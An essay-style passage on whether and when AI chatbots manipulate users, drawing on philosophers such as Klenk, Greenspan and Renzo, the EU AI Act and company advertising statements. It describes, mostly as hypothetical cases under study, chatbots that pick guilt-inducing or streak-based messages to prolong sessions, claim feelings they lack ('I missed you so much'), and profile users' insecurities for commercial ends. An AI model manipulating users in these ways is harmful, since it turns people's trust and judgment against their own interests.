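- **Intent needed.** The program has no intentions and therefore does not manipulate anyone, whatever it does to them.
- **A looser sense.** Manipulation proper requires intent, but technology can manipulate in a looser sense, as Pepp and colleagues hold, or exert what Sven Nyholm calls "manipulation-like" influence.
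- **Indifference.** The program manipulates to the extent that its way of influencing people shows no concern for how the influence works, which is Klenk's answer.
- **The designer's negligence.** The program is manipulative because its designers did not take enough care to prevent it from treating people manipulatively.

The first two answers are simple, but according to the encyclopedia, many readers are likely to find both unappealing. If intent is unnecessary, it is hard to say why a road sign that the wind has turned the wrong way is not a manipulator. If intent is necessary, a company can escape the charge of manipulation by letting software choose its words and never looking at them. Nyholm's phrase avoids both results, though it does not settle whom the student should complain about.

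Even among people, manipulation is not always planned. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means, and that the manipulator need not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention, which makes them feel guilty. This seems manipulative, although Joan does not consciously intend to make anyone feel guilty. Young children also manipulate their parents before they can devise complicated schemes.

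These cases weaken the argument that software cannot manipulate because it does not plot. They don't refute it, because Joan has a mind that could hold an unconscious motive, and a language model may not. Klenk avoids this problem by speaking of functions instead of motives. A subscription page that makes cancelling tedious has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designers intended, and a video site's "watch next" list has the function of keeping people watching. The session-length tutor's messages have a function in this sense, because the company keeps the ones that prolong sessions and discards the rest.

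The negligence answer is useful in practice because it identifies people who could have acted differently. Developers who let a program select wording by session length, and never read the messages it selects, have failed to take an obvious precaution. But this answer differs from Klenk's when a careful company fails. If the developers had checked for guilt and shame every week and still missed a new variant, they would not have been negligent, though the program would have been just as indifferent to the student's reasons.

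### What a company answers for after release

A company can be responsible for harm even if philosophers have not agreed about machine intent. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that companies can be morally responsible for harm their chatbots cause even if nobody intended it and nobody could have predicted the particular reply. They start from a modest duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. This duty of care covers only harm that one can prevent.

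Their title alludes to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a 1774 novel whose publication was followed by reports of suicides among young men. Goethe controlled every word of the book, but he could not see how a particular reader was reacting or change the copies already sold. A video-game developer can track how players behave in aggregate and release updates. A chatbot company writes less of the content than either, since users steer the conversation, but it can monitor individual conversations and change the product at any time. When the company behind Replika, a companion app, noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it updated them to reduce erotic role-play.

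A company therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that the model wrote the message. Voinea and colleagues accept that some harms are unforeseeable and don't ask companies to prevent every one. But if grave harms kept recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them, the responsible course might be to withdraw the chatbot.

This argument concerns harm, so it covers only some of the cases that trouble Klenk. A tutor that keeps a student working for ten more minutes by sending line (a) does her no obvious harm, however it chose the line. Some of the proposed precautions would also make tutoring worse. Voinea and colleagues suggest limiting memory and personalisation to reduce emotional attachment, but a tutor that could not remember last week's exercises could not tell the student that she had solved four of them.

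### Whether "I am proud of you" deceives anyone

Suppose the student gets the problem right and the tutor replies, "I am proud of you." If the program feels nothing, it is claiming a feeling it does not have. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, proposes conditions for persuasion in a democracy that forbid appeals to emotions the persuader does not share. Dowding had political argument in mind, and the rule works badly for software because a tutor without feelings could not appeal even to well-founded hope. Line (a) would then be as objectionable as a guilt trip. A weaker rule would require only that the evidence support the emotion, but that is the test of fit again, which ignores whether the speaker feels the emotion.

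A student who knows that the tutor is software may not believe that it feels pride. Voinea and colleagues argue that people treat chatbots much as they treat characters in novels. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compares reading fiction to a child's game of make-believe. A viewer can be frightened by the snakes in a horror film without believing that she is in danger. One woman who set up ChatGPT to play her boyfriend said, "I don't actually believe he's real", but added that his effects on her life were real. On this view, she is no more deluded than someone who cries at the end of a novel.

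The same paper describes limits to this comparison. A novel has covers and chapters, while a chatbot appears in a window much like the one people use to text their friends, remembers what they said last week, and is available at any hour. The paper calls this "leaky" fiction, and gives the example of a chatbot saying "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday." Such a message draws on the habits of real friendship, where someone who has been missed owes a reply. Children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles may find it especially hard to separate the fiction from real life. Character.AI displays a label saying that everything the character says is made up, but such a label may do little for a user in the middle of this kind of conversation.

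The two messages also differ in what they convey besides a feeling. The tutor's pride may be make-believe, but its praise is about the student's real work. If the program says it is proud after every answer, right or wrong, it can mislead her about how well she is doing at fractions, even if she has no illusions about its feelings. "I missed you so much" contains no comparable information and only gives the user a false reason to come back.

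A developer could avoid the problem by writing "That was a hard one, and you got it," which gives the student the same good news without claiming a feeling. On Klenk's account, it matters why the developer would prefer the version with pride. Using "I am proud of you" because young children understand it more readily than an assessment of their work is a respectable reason, but using it because a test showed that it lengthened sessions is not.

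### Intent in the EU's AI Act

Legislators have faced the same uncertainty about intent. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

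The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that the company set out to distort anyone's behaviour. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended significant harm either. The preamble makes an allowance for distortion caused by outside factors the company could not reasonably foresee or control, which is close to the standard that Voinea and colleagues defend. However, the Act also uses the word "purposefully", so a company whose software discovered guilt trips by itself could argue that nobody used the technique on purpose.

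The ban requires significant harm, which excludes most tutoring. Even repeating line (b) every night would be unlikely to violate it if the student lost only ten minutes of sleep. The ban would much more plausibly apply to a companion app that talked a depressed teenager out of seeing a doctor. It is therefore far narrower than Klenk's definition, under which a harmless message can be manipulative.

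### What users cannot see

A student who reads line (a) cannot tell which kind of program sent it. Klenk concedes that aims are not directly observable, and suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A difference would be a sign of indifference.

This comparison can fail for a single message in the very case that motivates the theory, since both tutors send (a). An auditor would have to look for situations where the two aims lead to different advice. Suppose it is eleven at night, the student has just solved five problems in a row, and her test is in the morning. A tutor built to inform her would say that she is ready and can stop. The session-length tutor would give her a reason to continue, perhaps a true one. The pattern should become clear over a few hundred such cases, but only someone with access to the program could run them.

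Klenk also suggests asking whether the designers of a meditation app would still have sent its reminders if the reminders had not shown users any reason to meditate. By Klenk's definition, a "yes" indicates manipulation, but the paper's discussion of this example gives "no" as the sign of manipulation, apparently by mistake.

Often no single purpose explains a chatbot's choice of words. Developers may train it on people's ratings, adjust it using return visits, and then give it written instructions to be honest, so all three can influence a single sentence. Klenk holds that an action is either manipulative or not, though its wrongness can vary in degree. This view is awkward when the purposes behind an action are mixed. It might be more realistic to ask how much the chatbot's messages would change if the developers removed session length from its training.

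Moral judgments sometimes depend on facts that the person affected cannot see. A patient can't tell from a prescription whether the doctor chose the drug because it was best or because the manufacturer paid for a holiday. People still think the doctor's reason matters, so they ask for records and disclosure rules. Applying Klenk's account to chatbots in practice would require similar measures.

A more basic worry is that every chatbot might count as manipulative. Klenk has suggested that machines may be unable to aim at revealing reasons because they do not grasp what a reason is, but also warns that a definition covering all generative AI would be useless. The appeal to functions offers a way to avoid that result. If developers select a tutoring chatbot's messages by testing whether students understand their own progress better afterwards, revealing reasons is part of the messages' function,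 whether or not the model understands anything.

### Harmless habits

The definition also covers much of ordinary life. A shopkeeper who says "Lovely choice!" to every customer chooses the words to make them feel good about buying, not to reveal a reason for the purchase. A teacher may say "Nearly there!" in the same spirit. Klenk accepts that very many commercial exchanges would count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation need not be wrong. Parents, for example, may often be justified in manipulating small children.

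This reply is consistent, but it makes the charge of manipulation less serious. In the later paper on generative AI, Klenk describes manipulation as a morally dubious form of influence that designers should try to avoid. If "Lovely choice!" is manipulation, designers have little reason to avoid all manipulation, and a critic of the session-length tutor has to explain why it is worse than the shopkeeper.

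One difference is that the shopkeeper's habit stays the same, while the program keeps testing new messages on thousands of students and adopts whichever ones keep them using it. If shame works better than encouragement next month, it will use shame. A student who receives only true and kind messages today has no assurance that tomorrow's will be the same. Checking each message for accuracy would not remove this risk unless the company also changed what the program selects for.

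## The view that a system paid by advertisers or by time spent should not work on feelings

How a company earns its money usually affects what it selects for. Imagine two chatbots that teach fractions. A school buys one for a fixed fee per pupil. The other is free and shows an advertisement after every few exercises, so its maker earns more the longer a student continues. Tonight both tell the girl that she solved four of these six problems last week. The sentence is true, and the hope it gives her is reasonable. Suppose both makers choose their messages by testing whether students understand their own progress better afterwards, which should satisfy Klenk.

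Some people would still object to the free tutor because they think a company that earns money from advertising or time spent should not work on its users' feelings, even if it uses the same words as a company that earns money another way. Taken literally, this rule would be impossible to follow, since even "Wrong, try again" affects a child's mood. A workable version would forbid deliberate appeals to feelings, such as praise, guilt and urgency, and allow plain information. The free tutor could then explain common denominators but not encourage the child.

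That is a real loss for the student, so the view needs good arguments.

### The terms of the relationship

In *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), Greenspan starts from Tom Sawyer, who has to whitewash a fence and pretends to enjoy it so much that his friends pay to do it for him. Nobody forces them, and they know what whitewashing is. The case differs from ordinary infectious enthusiasm because Tom plotted it. Greenspan argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because one party has set unfair terms for a social exchange, and compares this to a complaint about price-fixing.

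This account permits a good deal of emotional influence. People allow a teacher to motivate them and a friend to cheer them up, even by means that don't involve careful reasoning. A lecturer may play down the problems in a subject to avoid discouraging beginners. Greenspan thinks such tactics fall within the authority that people give to a teacher or a friend.

People who give others authority over them do so for a purpose. Greenspan imagines that Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens' song, and his crew then uses the opportunity to mutiny. He gave them that power voluntarily, but they still wronged him by using it for something else. A student who lets a tutor coax her gives up a much smaller power of the same kind, assuming that the coaxing is meant to help her learn fractions. If the company running the tutor uses it to sell more advertisements, it exceeds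 what she agreed to, even if the tutor says exactly what an honest teacher would say.

It may not be enough for companies to publish how they make money, and Greenspan's example of a difficult boss suggests why. The boss presents every unpleasant task as a favour, because there were worse ones to hand out, and the employees have to play along. They can see what is happening but can't discuss it openly, which makes the terms harder to challenge. A free chatbot that says "I'm always here for you" also presents a commercial exchange as a kindness. A user can look up the company's advertising policy, but it would feel odd to raise it during a conversation about her divorce.

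Some users don't realise that there are any terms to look up. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), researchers had people talk to a chatbot called Day and later showed them its strategy, including the psychological profile it had kept of each person. One participant said, "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals," though a single remark doesn't show how common that surprise was. The friendly conversations revealed enough for one profile to describe someone with deep-seated guilt who was generous to others, often at their own expense, and who responded well to gentle validation. Day was supposed to help that person become kinder to themselves. A company selling extra messages could use the same notes to decide which users to make feel guilty.

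Greenspan also points out that manipulators often exploit traits that their targets rightly value, such as politeness, sympathy and a sense of responsibility. A considerate person finds it hard to leave when someone seems hurt. Even if she knows that the character in her companion app is software, she may dislike being the sort of person who walks out on it.

Greenspan is more lenient towards people with little power, who may have no open way of getting what they need. This gives some excuse to an employee who lets the boss think a good idea was the boss's own, but not to a company with millions of users.

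### The Fake Friend Dilemma

The argument from broken terms assumes that users take a chatbot to be on their side. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) is named for the situation in which people trust an AI system that appears supportive but pursues goals that conflict with their own. Erickson sorts the possible harms into covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance, and considers structural and technical remedies. The list usefully goes beyond advertising, because a chatbot could betray a user's trust without selling anything. It could spread propaganda that a government paid for, or coax out personal details for a company to use elsewhere. Erickson doesn't measure how often these harms occur.

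Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, explain why people might trust chatbots too easily. Factory workers learn to trust a machine through training, certification and watching it perform, whereas people trust a chatbot partly because it writes fluently, answers at once and sounds as if it understands. These qualities are not evidence that the chatbot serves their interests. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers can generate warmth and confidence without matching competence.

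Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots to highly skilled salespeople whose goals are set by whoever deploys them. They go too far in saying that those goals rarely align with users' well-being, since a school that buys a tutor presumably wants its pupils to learn. But the comparison helps explain the unease about the free tutor. A customer in a car showroom expects flattery and gives it little weight, while a child doing homework has no reason to be on her guard and would learn less if she were.

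Showing users how a chatbot reasons may not help them much. *AI and My Values* (2026) is a study of chatbots that inferred people's values from casual conversation. In it, 65% of participants accepted that AI can understand human values, and 35% believed it can have them. Participants who could read the system's reasoning still couldn't tell whether its explanations served their interests or a hidden objective. The study had no hidden objective, so it doesn't show that anyone was misled, but it shows why users can't find out whose interests a chatbot serves by asking it.

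### Using a person's judgment for someone else's ends

Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) gives another reason to care about who benefits. Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her own reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On his account, she still uses her judgment, but it is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself."

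Suppose that at eleven at night the free tutor tells the student, "Don't break your streak." She likes to finish what she starts, a good quality that the tutor directs at a number on a screen. She reasons that stopping now would waste three weeks of effort, so she does another exercise and sees another advertisement. She does all the reasoning herself, as the company needs her to. Renzo regards this as a special way of using a person as a means, because the manipulator uses the capacity that makes that person an agent.

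On Renzo's account, some of the free tutor's messages are acceptable. If the tutor tells the student at five in the afternoon that she solved four of these six problems last week, and she tries again because of it, she has responded well to a good reason. Her effort also earns the company money, but cookbook publishers profit from their readers' efforts too.

Suppose a student is using a chatbot late on the night before a test, when she is ready and ought to sleep. If the chatbot mentions her score from last week but not how late it is, the omission can mislead her. A company that earns from time spent has a reason to design the chatbot this way.

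This argument faces a difficulty because Renzo's manipulator acts intentionally. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often missing when algorithms choose what people see. Developers may deliberately reward longer sessions without intending that a child reason badly, so Renzo's argument fits best where a company learns what its tutor is doing and lets it continue.

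Renzo extends the argument to paternalism, which means interfering with someone for her own good. Suppose the school's tutor falsely tells the student that her answers are getting worse so that she will go to bed. The school earns nothing from the lie, and the student wants to do well tomorrow. As with the kind teacher's lie, Renzo would still object that the school is imposing its own end on her, even though that end is her success.

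A critic of engagement-driven models therefore can't use Renzo to defend everything a non-commercial tutor does. Removing the advertisers would eliminate one motive for manipulation, but a well-meaning school could still manipulate its pupils.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) adds a concern for welfare to this Kantian one. Manipulation displaces the choices of the people whose own lives are at stake. A company's source of income seems to matter more to this concern than to the Kantian one. If a company replaces the student's judgment about her bedtime with its own, it is worse for her if the company earns more when she stays up.

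### Conflicts of interest

Neither Greenspan nor Renzo fully answers the opening case, in which the free tutor's maker chooses its messages carefully and has not yet misused anyone's trust. Professional ethics comes closer, because professions restrict some payments before anyone has given bad advice. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if she would have reached the right verdict. The parties can't tell whether the shares influenced her, and she may not know herself.

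The same reasoning applies to advisers. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may accept payment from someone other than the client only if the client gives informed consent, the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgment and the client's information stays protected. At the end of 2012, Britain's financial regulator stopped advisers from taking commission on the retail investments they recommended. Many of those advisers had presumably recommended sensible pensions, but their clients had no good way to tell which ones had.

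Some lawyers want technology companies to accept similar duties. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argues that online companies that collect personal data and invite people's trust should owe those people duties of care and loyalty. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interests, as doctors and lawyers must. Balkin would give online companies narrower duties than doctors have, and does not think making money from advertising is a betrayal in itself. Under this approach, the free tutor could carry advertisements, but its maker could not keep a child looking at them by using what it knows about her insecurities.

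In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that imposing duties of loyalty to users would work. They point out that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and ask how a business that depends on holding people's attention could also be loyal to those people. A doctor with a conflict of interest can usually give up the outside payment and still practise medicine, but a company that offers a free chatbot may have no other income. Someone who accepts this objection could argue for abandoning duties of loyalty or for restricting the business model directly. The second response is closer to the view that such companies should not work on feelings.

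Gulati and Oliver propose a weaker requirement for chatbots than a duty of loyalty: companies should disclose their commercial aims clearly and answer for the results, with closer oversight in health, finance, law and education. They warn that disclosure may reduce people's trust. That is a benefit where the trust was unfounded, but a company competing for users may disagree.

A legal duty might also remove the need to agree on a definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. If a student had a right to a loyal tutor, a disloyal one would wrong her whether or not its methods counted as manipulation. Someone would still have to show that anyone has such a right against a free app.

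Most popular search engines already have policies against considering advertisers' bids or revenue when they suggest queries to users, according to *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025). But *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) observes that charging per click gives search companies an incentive to blur the line between advertisements and ordinary results. A chatbot could put advertisements and ordinary answers in the same fluent paragraph.

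### A worked example

An invented example shows how a revenue motive can change a reply. On the night before the student's test, when she has practised enough, a chatbot considers two replies and sends the one with the higher score, where

score = user benefit + *w* × revenue

and *w* is the weight that the company gives to revenue. "Stop and sleep" has a user benefit of 3 and brings in no revenue. "Don't break your streak" has a user benefit of −1, since it costs her sleep, and brings in 2.

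| *w* | "Stop and sleep" | "Don't break your streak" | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | Stop and sleep |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Stop and sleep |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | Don't break your streak |

The streak message scores higher when −1 + 2*w* is greater than 3, that is, when *w* is more than 2. In general, the threshold for *w* is the difference in benefit divided by the difference in revenue, here 4 ÷ 2.

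Revenue can still affect the chatbot's choice when *w* is 1, a setting a company might consider careful because the harmful message loses. Suppose the chatbot has another option, "One more before bed?", with a benefit of 2.8 and revenue of 2. This beats "Stop and sleep" once *w* exceeds 0.1. A small weight on revenue mostly changes close decisions, which an auditor would find the hardest to criticise, and rarely produces a shocking message.

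Now suppose that the school pays the company according to how much its pupils' test results improve. A rested student does better on tests, so "Stop and sleep" brings in 2 and the streak message brings in nothing. "Stop and sleep" then scores 3 + 2*w* and the streak message scores −1, so "Stop and sleep" scores higher however heavily the company weights revenue.

Paying a company for learning gains protects the student only as far as those gains measure what matters to her. For example, if she is exhausted on a Saturday and wants to see her friends, "Go and see them" has a benefit of 3 and earns the company nothing, while "Do another hour" has a benefit of −1 but raises her test score enough to earn the company 2. The threshold is again 2.

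Developers seldom set *w* explicitly. A developer who trains a chatbot partly on return visits has in effect chosen a positive *w*. If the developer also estimates user benefit from how long people stay, the first term already rewards revenue, even when *w* is zero. Auctions for influence over a chatbot's text would make the weight explicit. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* describes one proposal that would also let advertisers bid to influence the model's further training.

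### Why Anthropic rejected advertising

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* also uses sleep as an example when explaining why the company keeps advertisements out of its chatbot. If a user mentions having trouble sleeping, an assistant with no advertising incentive would explore causes such as stress and habits. One supported by advertising would also have a reason to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. The company says that these aims often agree, but that the user could not tell when they conflicted.

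Anthropic objects even to advertisements that appear beside a conversation and don't affect the replies, because they would still give the company a reason to maximise the time people spend and how often they return, whereas the most useful conversation may be short. The company adds that developers don't yet fully understand how the goals they set turn into a model's behaviour, so an advertising goal could have unpredictable effects. This is a good reason for caution, because it applies even to a company with decent intentions. In the example, a developer might choose a small *w* and get a model that behaves as if it were larger.

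The company also predicts that advertising incentives would grow over time as they became part of revenue targets. It bases this prediction on the history of advertising-supported products but gives no examples. It concedes that advertisements users choose to see might avoid some of the problems, and that other companies could reasonably decide differently.

Anthropic is not neutral, since it sells subscriptions and business contracts and has used the absence of advertisements to promote Claude against ChatGPT. This doesn't refute its reasoning, but it is a reason to look at what the statement leaves out. Anthropic was still publishing the pledge in mid-October 2026. The pledge allows a change of policy and promises only that the company would explain its reasons.

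### Tutors who charge by the hour

A human tutor who charges by the hour has a financial interest in being needed, but few parents think the tutor should therefore avoid encouraging their child.

The two differ partly because a parent usually agrees to the paid tutor's hour in advance, so the tutor can't extend it by looking sad. The parent also knows about the fee, sees the school report and can find someone else. In Greenspan's terms, the exchange is explicit and someone can challenge it. The free tutor's maker, by contrast, earns money from decisions that a tired child makes alone, and it can test the tutor's encouragement on thousands of other children first.

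These differences are matters of degree, and a school or parent could narrow them. If the free tutor closed at nine o'clock and sent parents a weekly log, it would look much more like the person who charges £40. The comparison therefore weakens the claim that payment by time is wrong in itself. The remaining objection is to payment by time when the company also controls how long the session lasts and nobody else is watching.

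### Subscriptions

Subscriptions also reward retention, which Anthropic's statement does not discuss. A subscriber who feels attached to a chatbot is less likely to cancel. Companion apps can sell that attachment directly, and *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that such products turn intimacy into a commodity.

Still, a flat monthly fee gives a company less reason to prolong a given evening. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Stop and sleep" adds 1 to expected subscription income, because students who do well tend to renew, and "Don't break your streak" adds 1.5, because streaks are habit-forming. The difference in income is now only 0.5, so the system chooses the streak message only when *w* exceeds 8. With a companion app, the guilt-inducing goodbye might add far more to renewals than a friendly one, which would lower the threshold.

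Critics who make this argument should ask how much more a company earns when it acts against users' interests, rather than whether it is funded by advertising or subscriptions. A company that earns advertising revenue from short chatbot conversations about running shoes may have less reason to make people feel guilty than one that sells subscriptions to a companion and depends on their loneliness.

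### Good advice from someone with a motive

A doctor who is paid for each vaccination may still be right that a patient needs the vaccine, and the patient would be foolish to refuse it because of the fee. Similarly, when a chatbot tells a student "You solved four of these six last week," the statement is no less true because somebody earns money from it, and the student is no worse off for hearing it.

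Those who object to the free tutor can accept all of this. They object to relying on the adviser, and one piece of good advice doesn't make an adviser reliable. The philosopher Annette Baier suggested, roughly, that trust is appropriate if you would still trust the other party after learning what they are counting on. The free tutor's maker might have to tell the student, "We earn more when you carry on, and hope keeps children like you going." If she would be untroubled and do the next problem, her trust passes Baier's test. Many students probably would be untroubled by that, but fewer would be if the company had to say that guilt keeps them going.

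Greenspan doubts that this test catches everything. She describes an academic known for her high standards, whose colleagues put her in charge of a tenure decision because they don't want to be seen criticising the candidate themselves. The academic may know why they chose her, value the standards they are exploiting and even agree with them about the candidate, yet still resent being their puppet. A student might likewise approve of her persistence and be glad of the practice, but dislike finding out that a company had been using that persistence to fill advertising space.

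That resentment seems reasonable, but it is a weak basis for forbidding the free tutor to encourage anyone. The stronger basis is the risk that its maker will start choosing the tutor's words to make money, which neither the student nor her parents could easily detect. That risk depends on how companies behave when they earn money from attention, and on whether a company can keep advertisers from influencing its replies, as OpenAI says it does. If it can, a ban would take an encouraging tutor away from students who can't pay while protecting them from very little.

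## The view that commercial persuasion is acceptable when it is open and useful

People who defend commercial persuasion begin with the students who would lose their tutor's encouragement under a ban. They think a business may appeal to its customers' feelings if it does so openly, so that customers know who is paying and for what, and if the product is useful to them by their own standards. On this view, the free tutor may encourage the student as warmly as the school's tutor does, provided that she or her parents know about the advertisements and the practice makes her better at fractions. It may not secretly advertise a good calculator, or advertise a broken one even with a clear label.

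Much ordinary selling is both open and useful. A florist who reminds customers that their mothers would love to hear from them stirs up affection, and perhaps a little guilt, to sell tulips. The appeal is open because everyone knows the florist wants to make a sale, and it is useful because the mothers get flowers.

### Whether advertising overrides choice

Critics of advertising have long doubted that consumers are as free as this suggests. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and imagined demons giving a consumer a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots. If businesses create the wants they satisfy, their sales are poor evidence that anyone is better off. The economist Friedrich Hayek replied that people learn most of their wants from others, and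 that a taste for novels is still the reader's own even though hardly anyone would want to read novels if nobody had written any.

Later critics focused on advertisements that contain little information. A shopper can learn facts from a price list, even if the seller chose which ones to include, but learns nothing about cigarettes from a picture of a vigorous cowboy. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued that advertisements like the cowboy picture can be manipulative.

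Arrington (1982) sides with advertisers in *Advertising and behavior control*, which covers puffery (exaggerated praise), subliminal advertising and messages that an advertisement conveys without stating them. Arrington tests these techniques against four ideas associated with autonomy: autonomous desire, rational desire, free choice and control. If a runner buys shoes after seeing an advertisement with a photograph of a beach at dawn, one can ask whether she regards the desire for the shoes as her own, whether it makes sense given what she knows, whether she could have said no, and whether the advertiser controlled her or only made the shoes look attractive. In an ordinary purchase, the answers mostly favour the advertiser. Arrington concludes that advertising does not intrinsically or frequently violate autonomy in any of these senses, which allows for occasional violations.

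In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, Crisp examines the same four ideas and reaches the opposite conclusion. Crisp argues that persuasive advertising manipulates consumers without their knowledge and for no good reason, and that it causes desires in a way that removes the possibility of decision. Crisp also rejects the economist Philip Nelson's argument that such advertising is good for consumers even if it overrides their autonomy.

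Crisp is right that the runner's acceptance of her desire means less if she doesn't know where it came from, since her acceptance may show only that the technique worked. But this is an objection to concealment, and a defender of open persuasion can agree with it. One test is whether she would still accept the desire after learning how the company produced it. If she learned that ChatGPT had matched the shoes to her question about trails, she probably wouldn't mind. She might object if the company had waited to suggest them until she sounded unhappy about her weight.

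In a 1997 book, Michael Phillips accepted that some advertising is manipulative but argued from a large body of research that critics vastly overestimate its power. That research is less reassuring about chatbots than about billboards and television, because a chatbot can ask a customer why she is hesitating and answer the reason she gives. Advertisers evidently expect some effect. OpenAI reports that one online retailer earned three times what it spent on ChatGPT advertisements over 28 days, although companies choose which results to publicize, and some of those customers might have bought anyway.

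It is also somewhat condescending to see manipulation wherever people spend money unwisely. In *Phishing for Phools*, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call many sales practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire objects that they do so because they consider the resulting choices too irrational to have any other explanation. Someone could make the same mistake about a widower who pays for a companion app. The purchase may seem sad to an outsider, but the widower may simply enjoy the conversation, and his spending alone doesn't show that the company tricked him.

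### Buss and Cohen on harmless manipulation

Openness and usefulness would matter less if manipulation were usually harmless. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy, in part because a manipulator typically relies on the target to make a choice and so does not take the choice away. For example, a student can still close the laptop when the free tutoring chatbot sends "Don't break your streak" at eleven at night.

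Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all manipulation. Her main example is courtship. Early in a romance, people hide their worst habits, time their messages and pretend to be less eager than they are, and few would prefer to receive a frank statement of intentions and defects. Buss thinks romantic love often involves a good deal of manipulation and may require it.

Critics can answer that autonomy includes more than the ability to choose. False information may make a person less able to reach her own goals, and pressure can limit her self-government without amounting to coercion. Renzo argues that leaving the choice with the target is no defence, because the manipulator exploits that choice. Critics can also say that the manipulation people would agree to in courtship is not the wrongful kind. Courtship is also a poor comparison for a companion app, because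 two people on a date both risk being hurt, while the company behind the app can test a flirtatious message on a million users and lose nothing if it upsets one of them.

Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book defends manipulation more broadly. For Cohen, the mark of manipulation is that it resembles operating a machine. How close the resemblance is depends on several features, including whether the influencer exploits psychological weaknesses, how open the method is, whether its effects are unwelcome, and how far it departs from what people expect in that setting. No single feature is decisive. Cohen holds that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and seems bad only because people think of the extreme cases. In his view, much of it smooths over awkwardness and misunderstanding, and people could hardly live or work together without it.

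By this standard, a shopping chatbot's "Great question!" is at the harmless end of the scale, while a companion app that tells a lonely user his friends don't really care about him would score high on nearly every feature. Comparing the two this way is more sensible than treating both as suspect because both are manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a neutral use of "manipulation" misses part of the word's ordinary meaning, because people usually call an influence manipulative to criticise it. Even someone who accepts Cohen's definition would still have to explain why the bad cases are bad. A company can't defend a particular message by pointing out that most manipulation is harmless.

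A related defence is that a chatbot can't avoid influencing people's feelings, since every reply has some tone, so its maker may as well choose the tone that sells. The encyclopedia answers a similar argument about nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, with the example of Jones, who can't help bumping into other passengers in a crowded subway car. That doesn't excuse him if he shoves a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, a company has to pick some tone, but it is still responsible if it picks one that makes people feel guilty.

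### Access, matching and company

The practical argument for advertising starts with its benefit to people who would not or could not pay. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements would let more people use its tools without paying or with fewer limits. Free users who switch the advertisements off give up some messages and tools, which shows roughly what the advertisements fund. OpenAI ran a free version for more than three years without advertisements, so they seem to make the free plan more generous rather than make it possible, although investors might not have covered the cost indefinitely.

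Children may gain the most from this arrangement. OpenAI shows no advertisements to users it identifies as under 18. When a twelve-year-old uses a free account for help with fractions, adults' clicks on hotel offers help pay for it, and she sees no advertisements herself as long as OpenAI gets her age right.

People who don't buy the more expensive plans are more likely to see the advertisements, and some of them are the least able to afford an impulse purchase. A defender can reply that these users can choose between advertisements and tighter limits, and that many would resent losing that choice for their own protection. Schools and libraries could offer a better deal by paying for everyone, but many haven't.

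Advertising can also help the people who see it. Someone who types "mattress" into a search box tells a seller very little. A chatbot user might add that she sleeps on her side, has a bad back and can spend $600. OpenAI emphasizes this difference in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), and Qiu and Mei, who are wary of commercial influence, accept that people with too much information and too little time may benefit from relevant suggestions. They cite a twelve-month analysis of 973 shopping websites, which found that visitors from ChatGPT's unpaid links bought more often than visitors from paid social media advertisements. This suggests that chatbots can match people with products well, though it can't show that they would do so equally well if sellers paid for the links.

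A seller who understands a customer's feelings can sometimes help her more than one who ignores them. Suppose a woman has wanted to see Morocco for years but is nervous about travelling alone. A tour company's chatbot, clearly labelled as such, tells her: "About half the people on this tour come by themselves, and the guide meets you at the airport." If that is true, her fear subsides because the facts don't support it. The company makes a sale and she gets her holiday. A rule limiting the chatbot to prices and dates would have served her worse. OpenAI already lets people message some advertisers through the advertisers' ads, and the advertiser sees only what the person sends.

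The weak point of this view is that a customer can buy something and still be dissatisfied with it. An advertiser may pay more to reach a nervous traveller because she is easy to reassure, whether or not its tour is good. Refunds, reviews and repeat custom partly correct this, but they do so more reliably for mattresses than for a trip she will take once.

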